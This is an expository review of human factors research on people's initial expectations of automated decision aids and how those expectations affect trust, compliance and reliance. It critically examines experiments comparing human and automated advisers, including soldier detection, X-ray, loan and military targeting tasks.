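# Favourable first expectations of automation and early compliance with automated decision aids

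## Decision aids, compliance and the argument to be tested

An automated decision aid is a system that recommends an answer while a person makes the final decision. Examples include alarm systems in process plants, flight management computers and programs that suggest medical diagnoses. Organisations introduce these aids to reduce human error, but the benefit depends on whether people follow good aids and disregard poor ones. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this choice since at least the 1970s.

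Some studies find that many people who have not yet used a decision aid expect it to make fewer errors than a human adviser would. This expectation may lead them to follow the aid more readily at first, and then to hold its mistakes more heavily against it, but these are separate empirical claims. Testing them requires carefully defined terms, because the literature uses "trust", "reliance" and "compliance" loosely and sometimes interchangeably.

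### Expectation, trust and compliance in one task

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a laboratory task that produced much of the early evidence. Students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, each for roughly three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. The experimenters told the students that a computer routine, the "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If it classed a soldier as probably present, the screen showed "present" and a red circle; if not, it showed "absent" and a green circle. The student then decided whether a soldier was there, with no time limit, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The instructions said that reporting a soldier who was not there and missing one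 who was there were equally serious errors.

A researcher might study three different things about a student in this task: prior expectation, trust and compliance. The prior expectation is the student's belief about how accurate the detector will be, formed before seeing it perform. A researcher can measure it by asking how many of the 200 slides the detector will get wrong. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by depending on it. Compliance is the behaviour of following the detector's recommendation.

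Lee and See, following Ajzen and Fishbein's work on attitudes, describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Not everyone separates these terms. Dzindolet and colleagues describe one model that defines trust as the perceived probability that the system will perform reliably, so a measure called "trust" in one experiment can be called a forecast of accuracy in another.

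The soldier task shows why it is worth keeping belief, trust and behaviour separate. Suppose a student forecasts that the detector will make 20 errors in 200 slides, and it then shows "absent" when a soldier is in plain view. She may keep her forecast, since 20 errors leave room for this one, but feel uneasy about staking money on the next answer, in which case her trust has changed without a change in her belief. If the experimenter blurs the slides, she may follow the detector more often because she has less to go on herself, even if her forecast and trust stay the same. Belief can also change without a change in behaviour. In one of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues review, different groups learned that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, which presumably gave them quite different expectations, yet the students with the better detector did not rely on it more.

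A flight simulation produced a more striking gap. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes students who tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map, with prompts from an automated monitoring aid. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, but six contradicted the gauges or the map, which the students knew were always accurate. The students later estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82% on average, yet they carried out an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student carried out none. Because the students gave their estimates at the end of the session, when the wrong directives may already have lowered their opinion of the aid, we cannot tell from them what the students expected at the start. The results do show that people can have a modest opinion of an aid and still follow it against better evidence.

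Questionnaires about general trust are also a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) reviewed and re-examined research using the Disposition to Trust Inventory, a short set of questions about a person's tendency to trust, and concluded that it does not accurately predict whether people comply with AI advice. People's early behaviour did predict their later behaviour.

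### Narrow and broad senses of compliance

Some authors define "compliance" more narrowly. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment on warnings, first raised the possibility that users' trust in a warning system has two dimensions. Meyer developed this idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* into a distinction between compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance, which means refraining from action when it raises none. A guard complies by searching the hillside when the detector shows "present" and relies by walking on when it shows "absent". The two responses can vary separately because frequent false alarms give the guard reason to doubt "present", while frequent misses give reason to doubt "absent".

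Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, turned the distinction into a measurement. Their 80 participants inspected simulated products and decided whether to remove each one, first alone and then with a red cue ("sort out") or a green one ("pass"). The measure starts from the person's criterion *c*, a quantity from signal detection theory that expresses how reluctant someone is to report a fault:

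*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of faulty products the person removes, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound products the person removes, and *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A high *c* means that the person removes few products of either kind. Then:

compliance = *c* (unaided) − *c* (red cue)

reliance = *c* (green cue) − *c* (unaided)

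Positive compliance means a red cue made the person more willing to remove the product, and positive reliance means a green cue made the person less willing to remove it.

The unaided baseline is useful because the agreement rate, which is how often someone's answer matches the aid's, overstates the aid's influence. If a student working alone is right on 80% of slides, a detector is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, then both are right on 72% of slides and both are wrong on 2%. Their answers match 74% of the time even if the student never looks at the detector. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* uses the same comparison, defining compliance as people taking a necessary action more often with a warning system than without it, and reactance as people taking it less often.

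The distinction between acting and refraining matters little for most decision aids. In the soldier task, the student must give an answer either way, and "absent" is as much a recommendation as "present". From here on, "compliance" therefore means following an aid's recommendation, whatever it is. Many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" for much the same behaviour. The narrower senses of the two terms matter only where an experiment measured responses to alarms and to their absence separately. As *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out, these behavioural terms have the advantage that an observer can record what someone did without assuming that trust, or anything else in particular, caused it.

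### Misuse and disuse

Whether compliance is good depends on the aid. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual terms for the two errors, misuse for overreliance on automation and disuse for its neglect or underutilisation. Dzindolet and colleagues defined the two by reference to a rational decision maker, who relies on the aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Misuse is then relying on the aid when ignoring it would give a better result, and disuse is ignoring it when relying on it would.

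This standard applies to a policy of following or ignoring the aid, and is easily confused with the outcome of a single decision. When students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the probability that a student erred on slides where the detector was wrong, and disuse as the probability that a student erred where it was right. Misuse was 0.27 and disuse 0.13, so they concluded that misuse was more common. But suppose the student who is right on 80% of slides alone cannot tell which of her own answers are right. If the detector is right on 90%, her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then err on every slide where it erred and on no others, and would be classed as a severe case of misuse. The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 therefore shows that the detector's answers influenced the students, but it is much weaker evidence that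 they relied on it too much.

Current work on AI systems uses the terms overreliance and underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as an action, distinct from any feeling about the system. The definition includes both adopting a wrong output and delegating a task that one should have kept. Counting the adoption of a wrong output as overreliance raises the same difficulty, since even a sensible user of a good but imperfect aid will sometimes adopt one.

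### Two biases with similar names

Bias toward automation is the initial expectation that an automated aid will perform better than a human one. Dzindolet and colleagues use the term for their finding that students forecast fewer errors from the detector than from a previous participant. Mosier and Skitka coined a different term, automation bias, in 1996 for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking out and weighing the relevant information oneself. Automation bias is a way of making decisions once the aid's output is on the screen, whereas a person can have a bias toward automation before ever encountering the aid.

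Skitka divides automation bias errors into two types. People can make either type without having a high opinion of the machine. Omission errors occur when people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the flight simulation, students with the monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Commission errors occur when people follow a wrong directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as the students with the aid did with the six wrong directives.

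Dzindolet and colleagues, who warn that the two names are similar, would also expect people to use a human adviser's answer as the same kind of shortcut. If they are right, automation bias can explain why people follow an aid, but not, by itself, why they would follow it more than they would follow a person.

It should also disappear when the advice comes too late to serve as a shortcut. In a second group of studies, the students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct answer earning $0.50 in cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the change from misuse to disuse to the timing of the advice. Timing may well be part of the reason,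 but the measures also differed, since the first studies counted errors slide by slide and the second recorded a single choice about payment.

### The four premises

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before experience, people expect automated aids to err less than human ones.
2. That expectation raises the aid's perceived utility, meaning how accurate people think it is compared with themselves.
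3. People therefore follow the aid more in early trials than they would follow the same advice from a human.
4. The aid's errors then lower trust and compliance more than a human's errors would.

Premise 1 is false if people who have seen neither adviser at work expect the program to make at least as many errors as the person, given the same task and the same description of skill. A forecast for the program alone cannot test this premise, because people may be just as optimistic about a human.

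A student can expect the detector to beat other students and still believe that her own eyes are better than either. Premise 2 therefore needs its own evidence, and it would be undermined if people who expected more of an aid rated it no higher relative to themselves than people who expected less. This comparison also may not govern behaviour. Wiczorek and Meyer found that trust in the aid was associated with greater reliance on it, while confidence in one's own performance had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with users weighing one against the other. Their participants had practised with the aid for 80 trials, with feedback on every decision, before they first rated their trust in it. The result is therefore evidence against such weighing in experienced users, but it leaves open what newcomers do.

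Testing premise 3 requires giving people identical advice labelled as coming from a "program" or a "person" and examining their first decisions, before they have good evidence of the adviser's accuracy. Equal compliance, or greater compliance with the person, would count against the premise. Low compliance with the program would not by itself count against it. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people simultaneous advice from an automated and a human adviser in an X-ray screening task and found high disuse of both. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues also compared reliance on automated and human aids, in three experiments with nearly 275 students.

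The "therefore" in premise 3 also needs testing. People might follow a program more than a person for reasons unrelated to expected accuracy. Among students who had to explain why they staked their coupons on their own answers, about 44% of those with a human aid appealed to fairness or a duty to rely on themselves, compared with about 17% of those with an automated one. If such scruples make people reluctant to use another person's work, they could comply more with the machine even when they expect both aids to be equally accurate. The claim about behaviour would then be true, but higher expectations would not explain it.

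Premise 4 fails if people react as strongly to the same error when the adviser is labelled human as when it is labelled a machine. Its claims about trust and compliance are separate, and one could hold without the other. If people trust the machine more at first, a steeper drop may only bring that trust down to the level of their trust in the human adviser. If an experiment reports the size of the drop without the levels before and after, readers cannot tell whether people judged the machine more harshly or corrected an inflated expectation.

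## What people expect of an aid before using it

Dzindolet and colleagues collected the original evidence for premise 1 in 1999 and described it in their 2001 report. Students who were about to judge the 200 Fort Sill slides learned that they would see an aid's answer to each slide before giving their own. The aid was the contrast detector for half of the students and the previous participant for the rest. The experimenters warned all the students that their aid was not perfect, then asked how many errors it would make.

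On average, the students expected the program to make 14.19 errors (about 93% correct) and the previous participant to make 46.17 (about 77% correct). About half the slides contained a soldier, so guessing every time would produce about 100 errors. The students therefore expected the program to avoid about 86% of those errors and the previous participant to avoid about 54%. Dzindolet and colleagues remark that the forecast for the previous participant was only 27% better than chance, meaning 27 percentage points above 50%.

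This is close to the test that premise 1 needs. No student had seen either adviser at work, and both groups estimated how many errors their adviser would make on the same 200 slides. Counts are easier to compare than ratings because fourteen errors in 200 means the same thing whether a program or a person makes them. If the groups had instead rated their advisers out of five, a four might have meant "good for a program" and a three "fair for a person".

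The students appear to have made forecasts only for the aid they were about to use. They did not have to rank a machine against a person, and doing so might have exaggerated the difference. However, because the difference is between the averages of two groups, it does not show that any individual student expected more from the program than from a person.

Those averages come without any measure of spread, which matters because Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that many people predict "nearly perfect" performance from automated aids. If 90 of 100 students forecast 5 errors and the other 10 forecast 97, the average would be 14.2, and most of the group would expect something close to perfection. If all 100 forecast about 14 errors, the average would be the same, but every student would expect the program to be wrong on about one slide in 14. Both patterns would show a large advantage for the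 program over the person, but only the first fits the stronger claim of near-perfection well.

### Whether the expectation is a mistake

Dzindolet and colleagues treat the students' "bias toward automation" as a source of error. In their framework, a person's estimate of an aid reflects the aid's actual reliability, distorted by this bias. They argue that before working with an aid, people have to rely on stereotypes about how automated aids perform.

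The forecasts alone do not show a distortion, because calling them mistaken would require knowing how many errors the program and the previous participant really made. The experimenters could also set the program's accuracy. In the related experiment, where they set the detector's accuracy at 60%, 75% or 90%, a forecast of 93% would have been too high in every condition, but the students making forecasts in 1999 had no such information. They also had some reason to expect a program to do well at this task. Each photograph vanished after about three quarters of a second, and a routine that could scan the whole image might reasonably seem better placed than a person who had only glimpsed it.

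Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. The same idea applies to forecasts. "Bias" can mean either that people expect more of programs than of other people or that their expectations are inaccurate. People can expect more of programs and still be well calibrated about both, if the programs are better. Premise 1 requires only the difference in expectation. Whether that difference leads to misuse depends on the aid people are then given.

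### What the students were comparing

One group received a more informative description of its adviser than the other. According to Lee and See, people judge an automated system using information about its purpose, its process (how it works) and its performance. The name "contrast detector" alone conveys a purpose and something of the process. If the students heard the fuller account that Dzindolet and colleagues gave in the related experiment, they also knew that someone had written the routine specifically to help with this task. "The previous participant" conveys little more than that the person had recently taken part in the same experiment.

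Part of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for a purpose-built tool over an untrained stranger. A fairer comparison might also describe the person's method, such as searching each photograph for the outline of a helmet, or describe the program as vaguely as the person. If the gap shrank, the students' expectations would depend partly on the description, as well as on the adviser being a machine.

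The students may also have doubted the previous participant's effort. Judging 200 similar slides is dull, and Dzindolet and colleagues predict that people put less effort into boring tasks. A student who expected a peer to lose concentration partway through could forecast 46 errors without thinking that people are bad at finding soldiers. The forecast would still show that the student expected more errors from a human adviser, but the student might not expect as many from someone with a professional reason to pay attention. Expectations of an expert in reading photographs could differ again, but the 1999 forecasts provide no evidence about them.

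The sample also limits how far the result applies, because the students came from one university. Lee and See list cultural differences and a person's general tendency to trust among the influences on how people come to rely on automation. Older workers, or people with years of experience in the job the program was meant to assist, might have given quite different numbers.

### What a forecast of errors leaves out

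A forecast covers only part of what people might expect of an adviser. Lee and See's collection of definitions of trust includes two from Barber (1983): the expectation of "technically competent role performance", and the expectation that someone will meet their obligations and put another's interests before their own. Asking people how many slides an aid will get wrong addresses only competence. A student could expect the program to make few errors and still prefer the previous participant, whom she might expect to care about helping her.

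The total also combines two kinds of error. Fourteen errors could be 14 missed soldiers, 14 empty hillsides marked "present", or any mixture of the two. Of two students who forecast the same total, one could therefore have reason to doubt the detector's "present" answers and the other its "absent" answers.

Even an accurate forecast does not determine what someone will do. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three ways an operator can choose badly between automation and manual control. The operator may fail to notice that both options are available (a recognition error), misjudge how useful one of them is (an appraisal error), or knowingly pick the option with the worse expected result (an action error). An inflated forecast of the program's performance can lead to an appraisal error. A student can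 still commit an action error if she expects the program to outperform her but chooses her own answers anyway.

### The older claim that people start out negative

Dzindolet and colleagues present their result as a departure from earlier research, which they say had reported that people tend to have negative initial expectations of automation. They cite Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry (1973), in *Cognitive Reliability in Manned Systems*, as an example. If that earlier work had found that people expected more errors from machines than from other people, the evidence on premise 1 would directly conflict.

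The 1973 paper came from the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences and was about the reliability of systems that combine people with hardware. According to its abstract, people often compensate for hardware errors by drawing on other information and past experience, but their own errors in handling information often make the whole system less reliable. Halpin and colleagues call this human contribution "cognitive reliability" and attribute it to a mixture of attitudinal and structural factors. The attitudinal factors could well include attitudes toward the machine, but the abstract contains no mention of a forecast of accuracy or a comparison between a machine and a human adviser.

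Lee and See cite the same 1973 paper for a different purpose, as one of the laboratory studies showing that trust is a meaningful concept for describing how people deal with automation. The two citations are compatible, since an experiment could find both that trust matters and that people begin with little of it. But neither Lee and See nor Dzindolet and colleagues report a figure from the paper that could be compared with 14.19 and 46.17.

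Premise 1 compares expectations of automation with expectations of people, so low expectations of automation would not contradict it by themselves. Someone who expects 60 errors in 200 from a program has a fairly low opinion of it, but if she expects 80 from a person, she still has a bias toward automation as Dzindolet and colleagues use the term. The 1973 work would contradict them only if it showed lower expectations of machines than of people doing the same job.

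General attitudes toward computers are a poor guide to what people expect of a decision aid. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* contrasts a 1970 North American study, in which people saw computers either as beneficial tools or as "awesome thinking machines", with an Australian survey taken about a decade later. The Australians expressed much concern about losing jobs to computers, about their dehumanising effects and about the control they could exercise over people's lives. People can have all these worries without believing that computers make mistakes. A clerk, for example, may fear that a computer will replace her because she expects it to do her job accurately.

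The same caution applies to behaviour at work. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, a case Zuboff described in 1988. The operators may have expected errors before trying the controllers, but they may equally have seen errors or wanted to keep control of the process. Their refusal alone does not show what they would have predicted on the first day.

The 1973 claim is therefore weak evidence against premise 1. The 1999 study at least collected numerical answers to the relevant question, while the surveys and the paper mills concern attitudes and behaviour that would fit almost any forecast.

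### How a forecast became a "positivity bias"

Later writers often state the result more broadly, saying that people have a "positivity bias" toward automated systems, meaning that they report higher initial trust in them, presumably because they assume that machines are nearly perfect. On this account, early trust rests on faith because the user has no experience to go on. For the bias, these writers usually cite a set of trust experiments that Dzindolet and others published in 2003. Some of the same researchers produced the 1999 results, so agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected laboratories would be.

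The 1999 forecasts were about the errors one detection program would make, so the broader statement goes beyond them in referring to trust in automated systems in general. It also tends to omit the comparison with a human adviser.

Describing the forecasts as "trust" matters little if trust is simply perceived reliability, but on Lee and See's definition they are only one part of trust. Calling them "faith" goes a step further, because Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, used that word for confidence that a system will behave as expected in situations the user has not yet met. A forecast for 200 slides of familiar terrain hardly tests such confidence.

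The broader statement rests partly on reviews. *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) is an integrative review that compares the two forms of trust by drawing together existing findings. Such a review interprets existing evidence, so citing it alongside the original experiments should not count as another replication.

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a much broader systematic review also titled *Trust in Automation*, covered 101 papers containing 127 eligible studies. They searched for research from January 2002 to June 2013, so the 1999 forecasts fall outside the period. Each study had to involve people using an automated system to achieve a goal, and had to measure how trust, or a behaviour related to it, varied with something else. A study could meet these criteria without asking participants anything before they began, and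 without including a human adviser. A claim about initial trust in the review is therefore not the combined finding of all 127 studies. The total indicates how much research on trust in automation existed, but we can infer little from it about how many studies tested whether people initially expect more of machines than of people.

Hoff and Bashir organise their findings into a model with three layers of variability in trust, which they call dispositional, situational and learned. The model fits poorly with an unqualified claim that people start out positive. If trust varies with the person and the circumstances, average first expectations may differ between laboratories, even when neither group has used the system.

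Studies with both human and automated advisers are less common than the size of the literature suggests. Pearson and colleagues (2016) observed that very little work had examined whom people trust when the two disagree. They discuss a related experiment by Lyons and Stokes (2012), in which people relied more heavily on automation in riskier scenarios. However, the experiment did not measure trust, and the human source's recommendations may have been inconsistent, which could have driven people toward the automation for reasons unrelated to their first expectations.

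Researchers also sometimes infer people's initial trust from what they do later. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which participants flew manually while automation handled a monitoring task. When the automation's accuracy stayed constant, participants relied on it too much, whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. When its accuracy alternated between those levels every ten minutes, they monitored it properly. Singh and colleagues suggested that both groups may have started with equal trust, which then declined in the group with variable automation. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes equal initial trust, which the experimenters could have checked by asking participants for a forecast before the first session, as Dzindolet and colleagues did.

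### Carrying the result over to AI advisers

The gap of 32 errors between program and person is specific to its time and task, and is not an estimate of what people now expect from AI systems. The contrast detector did one narrow job, and few of the students had probably used anything like it. Someone who meets an unfamiliar AI adviser today may already have used several others. Their forecast is still a prior expectation, since they have not seen this adviser perform, but it draws on experience with similar systems as well as on stereotypes about machines. That experience could raise or lower the forecast.

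The label "AI" is a further complication, because it could bring to mind a chatbot, a medical imaging program or a character in a film, and a person's forecast may depend on which one they imagine. The students in 1999 were judging a named program with a stated function, so a study that asked about AI in general and found lower expectations than theirs would not show that the original gap had closed.

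A comparable test would give an AI system and a human adviser the same task and describe their skill in equal detail. Before either gave any advice, participants would estimate how many errors each would make. The full distribution of answers would show whether people expect near-perfection or just something better than a person. Asking some participants about an untrained peer and others about a trained specialist would show how much any gap between the AI and the human depends on which human is used.

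## When people favour the human adviser instead

The clearest challenge to premise 1 comes from three online experiments that researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin ran between November 2020 and April 2021. The researchers expected people to trust a machine more than a human adviser, at least until the machine made a mistake. In all three experiments, participants trusted the human more.

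Each participant made ten decisions with one adviser. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI using deep neural networks, others that it was a well-established decision support system with a fixed algorithm, and others that it was a colleague who had handled many previous cases and knew which details mattered. They told everyone that their adviser was more than 90% reliable and that people now widely used this kind of support for such decisions. These descriptions were much more evenly matched than "contrast detector" and "previous participant" in the 1999 forecasts.

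In the first experiment, participants read about fictional applicants for bank loans, including their jobs, debts and securities, and decided how much of the requested loan to grant. In the second, they looked at simulated X-rays and estimated how much of each image was brighter than a set shade, which supposedly indicated possibly malignant tissue. In the third, they estimated the proportion of orange pixels in pictures of chemical containers to judge whether the containers were safe to store. In each experiment, half of the participants received a seventh recommendation that was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts. The other half received only correct recommendations.

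After the tenth decision, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would want this kind of adviser alone to judge their own case.

| Average rating | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: loans | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| Trust: X-rays | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Trust: chemical plant | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |
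| Willingness to be assessed: loans | 2.79 | 3.68 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to be assessed: X-rays | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Willingness to be assessed: chemical plant | 2.35 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

The human led the AI by about 8 points for loans, 17 for X-rays and 12 for the chemical plant, and none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. The researchers chose the later tasks partly to see whether the loan result came from the kind of judgement involved. The human still led in those tasks, even though analysing images seems a natural job for a machine and the containers had only serial numbers, so there was no person whose circumstances a human might understand better.

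The preference tended to reverse when participants imagined being assessed themselves, although not for every machine. When they imagined borrowing money, they preferred either machine to the human. For X-rays, only the conventional system had a clear advantage over the human. The chemical task did not involve assessing a person, so participants imagined living near the storage site, and only the AI had a clear advantage over the human. All nine averages were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants were reluctant to be judged by any of these advisers alone, but less reluctant about some of the machines than about the human.

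The researchers suggest that people being assessed want objectivity and consistency, which they associate with machines. The reversal is hard to explain by expected accuracy alone. If participants trusted the human colleague because they expected fewer mistakes from the colleague, they should also have wanted the colleague to read their own X-ray.

### What ratings after ten decisions can show

Premise 1 is about what people expect before they use an aid, but the Berlin participants gave their ratings afterwards. They could have started with higher expectations of the AI and lost them while using it.

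The human's lead in trust did not depend on whether participants had seen the bad seventh recommendation, so a visible mistake by the AI cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers repeated the X-ray experiment using only correct recommendations, participants still trusted the human more than either machine, both on the researchers' single question and on a widely used questionnaire.

Participants may still have thought their adviser made mistakes. The example cases at the start showed how earlier decisions had turned out, but participants received no feedback on their own ten decisions. If a correct recommendation looked wrong to them, they could count it against the adviser. On average, they estimated their adviser's reliability at about 85% for loans, 77% for X-rays and 75% for the chemical plant, when it was really 90% or 100%. If people judge a machine more harshly than a human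 for apparent errors, they could have favoured the AI at first and the human adviser by the end, even if the AI made no errors.

There is some evidence that preferences can shift toward the human adviser. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) summarises an X-ray screening task by Merritt and colleagues in which people's first choices favoured the automated adviser and later ones moved toward the human one. A rating taken only at the end of such a task would have missed the early preference.

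People sometimes trust a human adviser more at first. Over twelve rounds of an online hiring experiment, participants evaluated sets of applicants that either a person or an automated system had preselected. They initially trusted the automated system less. If they gave their first trust rating after seeing a set of applicants, though, it would already reflect a little experience.

The Berlin experiments have a second limitation as tests of premise 1. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to estimate the number of errors, whereas the Berlin researchers told participants how reliable each adviser was and gave the same figure for all of them. Participants who believed that figure had no reason to expect more errors from the AI than from the colleague. In the loan experiment, participants do seem to have treated the advisers as equally accurate. They reported more trust in the human, but their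 reliability ratings did not differ between the human and the machines, and neither did how closely they followed the advice.

The loan result therefore counts against the broad claim that people trust automation more than humans, but not against the narrower claim that they expect it to make fewer errors. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and an attitude toward an adviser can depend on more than its accuracy. One possible factor is responsibility. Participants in the loan experiment rated whether their adviser took responsibility for its actions, giving the human an average of 5.08 out of 7, the AI 3.66 and the conventional system 3.40. The gaps were wider for X-rays. When rating trust, some people may have been thinking partly about who would be held responsible for a bad decision, but the experiments did not test whether responsibility caused the difference in trust.

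### An AI between an expert and a novice

The human adviser in the 1999 forecasts was an untrained peer, but the one in the Berlin experiments was an experienced colleague. Perhaps people expect automation to beat an ordinary person but not an expert.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), from the same Berlin group, tested this explanation experimentally in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*. Each participant worked on a simulated medical X-ray task with the same adviser throughout, either an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support went from perfect to imperfect and back to perfect. The researchers measured trust, perceived reliability and behaviour.

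Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least, and perceived reliability followed the same order, as the explanation predicts. This order also reconciles the two earlier results, because an AI can rank above one human and below another in the same task. Perceived reliability is closer to a forecast of errors than trust is, so this result is better evidence about expected accuracy than the loan experiment.

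In their abstract, Rieger and colleagues describe trust forming, dissolving and recovering as the support changed, but they mention no rating before the first trial. If participants first rated their adviser at the end of the perfect phase, the ranking has the same limitation as the earlier Berlin results. It would show what people thought of an AI, an expert and a novice after all three had done equally well, but not what they expected at the start. The abstract also gives the ranking only for trust and perceived reliability, so it does not show that people followed the expert's advice more than the AI's.

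The authors conclude that the results "strongly imply the existence of an imperfect automation schema". In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues first define the term as lower trust in AI-based than in human support agents, then specify that trust in AI stays below trust in human experts. The second description fits the evidence better, because participants trusted the AI more than the novice, who was also a human support agent. Taken alone, the comparison with the novice would seem to support premise 1.

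The words "expert" and "novice" also indicate how skilled an adviser is, which the word "AI" does not. Someone who hears "novice" has reason to expect mistakes, while someone who hears "AI" has to guess how good it is. One way to make the comparison fairer is to describe both the machine and the human as experts. Marchand and colleagues report that Lerch and colleagues (1997), Pearson and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2021) all found that people tend to trust the human more when both advisers seem highly expert. Pearson's group attributed this to people seeing more expertise in a human expert than in an automated one. If so, calling both advisers experts does not make people expect the same performance from them.

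The 2024 experiment also tested forgiveness, meaning how little trust or compliance falls after an adviser's error and how readily it returns. Trust, perceived reliability and behaviour all got worse when the support became imperfect and recovered when it became perfect again. Forgiveness did not differ between the AI, the expert and the novice. In the three earlier experiments, participants were likewise no more lenient toward the human's obvious mistake than toward a machine's.

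This is a problem for premise 4 as well as premise 1. If errors damage trust in a machine because people expected so much of it, the damage should depend on how high their expectations were. Participants rated the expert above the AI, so this account would not predict that the AI would lose more trust than the expert. But they rated the AI above the novice, so its errors should have disappointed them more than the novice's, and apparently they did not. However, the researchers planned each of the three earlier experiments to have about a 90% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller difference in forgiveness.

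### When the two advisers disagree

Each participant in the Berlin experiments had only one adviser, but some jobs involve several, whose advice can conflict. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, gives the example of a mid-air collision in 2002. The automated systems on the two aircraft told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. An air traffic controller had told the second pilot to descend. He followed the controller, and the planes collided.

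In their own experiment, 126 students, aged 19 on average, had to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map showed where bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active, which implicitly favoured one route. An intelligence officer recommended a different one in a 30-second video. After choosing, the students completed separate questionnaires about their trust in the human and in the automation.

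Students who thought the situation riskier reported more trust in the officer, but perceived risk was unrelated to their trust in the map. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. The workload result is less certain because answers to the workload questions were not very consistent with one another (reliability was 0.49, compared with 0.87 or more for the trust questionnaires). The experimenters also did not vary the risk and asked about it after the choice, so students who already trusted the officer and had heard him describe the dangers may have come to see the mission as riskier.

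We cannot tell from the experiment which adviser the students trusted more overall, because the two questionnaires used different questions and their scores are not on a common scale. The comparison was also uneven because the officer explicitly recommended a route, while students had to work one out from the map. Marchand and colleagues cite another 2016 paper by Pearson's group, also with 126 students averaging 19 years old, in which choices did not differ significantly between the human and the automated aid. Lyons and Stokes, however, found that participants relied more on automation in riskier scenarios. Their 40 participants came from an air base and averaged 36 years old, so Marchand and colleagues wondered whether older and more experienced people might be more inclined to favour machines.

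They tested this with 37 French student pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46, all of them men. The participants imagined flying a mission against enemy targets close to friendly troops. On each of 64 trials, they saw two satellite images of different places, both matching the target's description. One came from a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to their targets, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Text and a gauge showed each adviser's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the participant had five seconds to choose an image. The researchers had balanced the pairs so that neither image by itself was more likely to be chosen.

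When the two advisers were equally reliable, the operational aircrew chose the soldier's image 71% of the time, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The student pilots chose it 60% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.07). The difference between the groups could also be chance (p = 0.08), so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that experience strengthens the preference for a human. Even a real difference would be hard to attribute to experience alone, because the operational aircrew were also older and familiar with real missions of this kind.

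Both the students and the operational aircrew tended to follow the more reliable adviser, but less consistently when that adviser was the drone. When the soldier was more reliable, the students chose his image 76% of the time and the aircrew chose it 89% of the time. When the drone was more reliable, the students chose its image 63% of the time and the aircrew chose it 72% of the time.

These choices were closer to first impressions than the Berlin ratings were, since participants learned each adviser's accuracy from the figures on the screen. But the figures also make it hard to treat the choices as expectations of accuracy. An aircrew member who believed that both advisers were right 70% of the time had no reason to expect fewer errors from the soldier. He might have doubted the drone's figure, especially if he had worked with such soldiers but never with such a drone. Or he might have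 believed both figures and felt more comfortable acting on a soldier's word with friendly troops nearby. The preference for the soldier was about as strong when both advisers were right 20% of the time as when both were right 90%, which looks more like a general preference for the human than a careful estimate of errors.

*Putting a human in the loop* reports the opposite preference. Participants could delegate a decision to an algorithm or to another human, and were told that the two were equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The figure was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust the recommendation instead of handing over the decision completely. Being able to adjust it is closer to using a decision aid, because the person keeps the final say.

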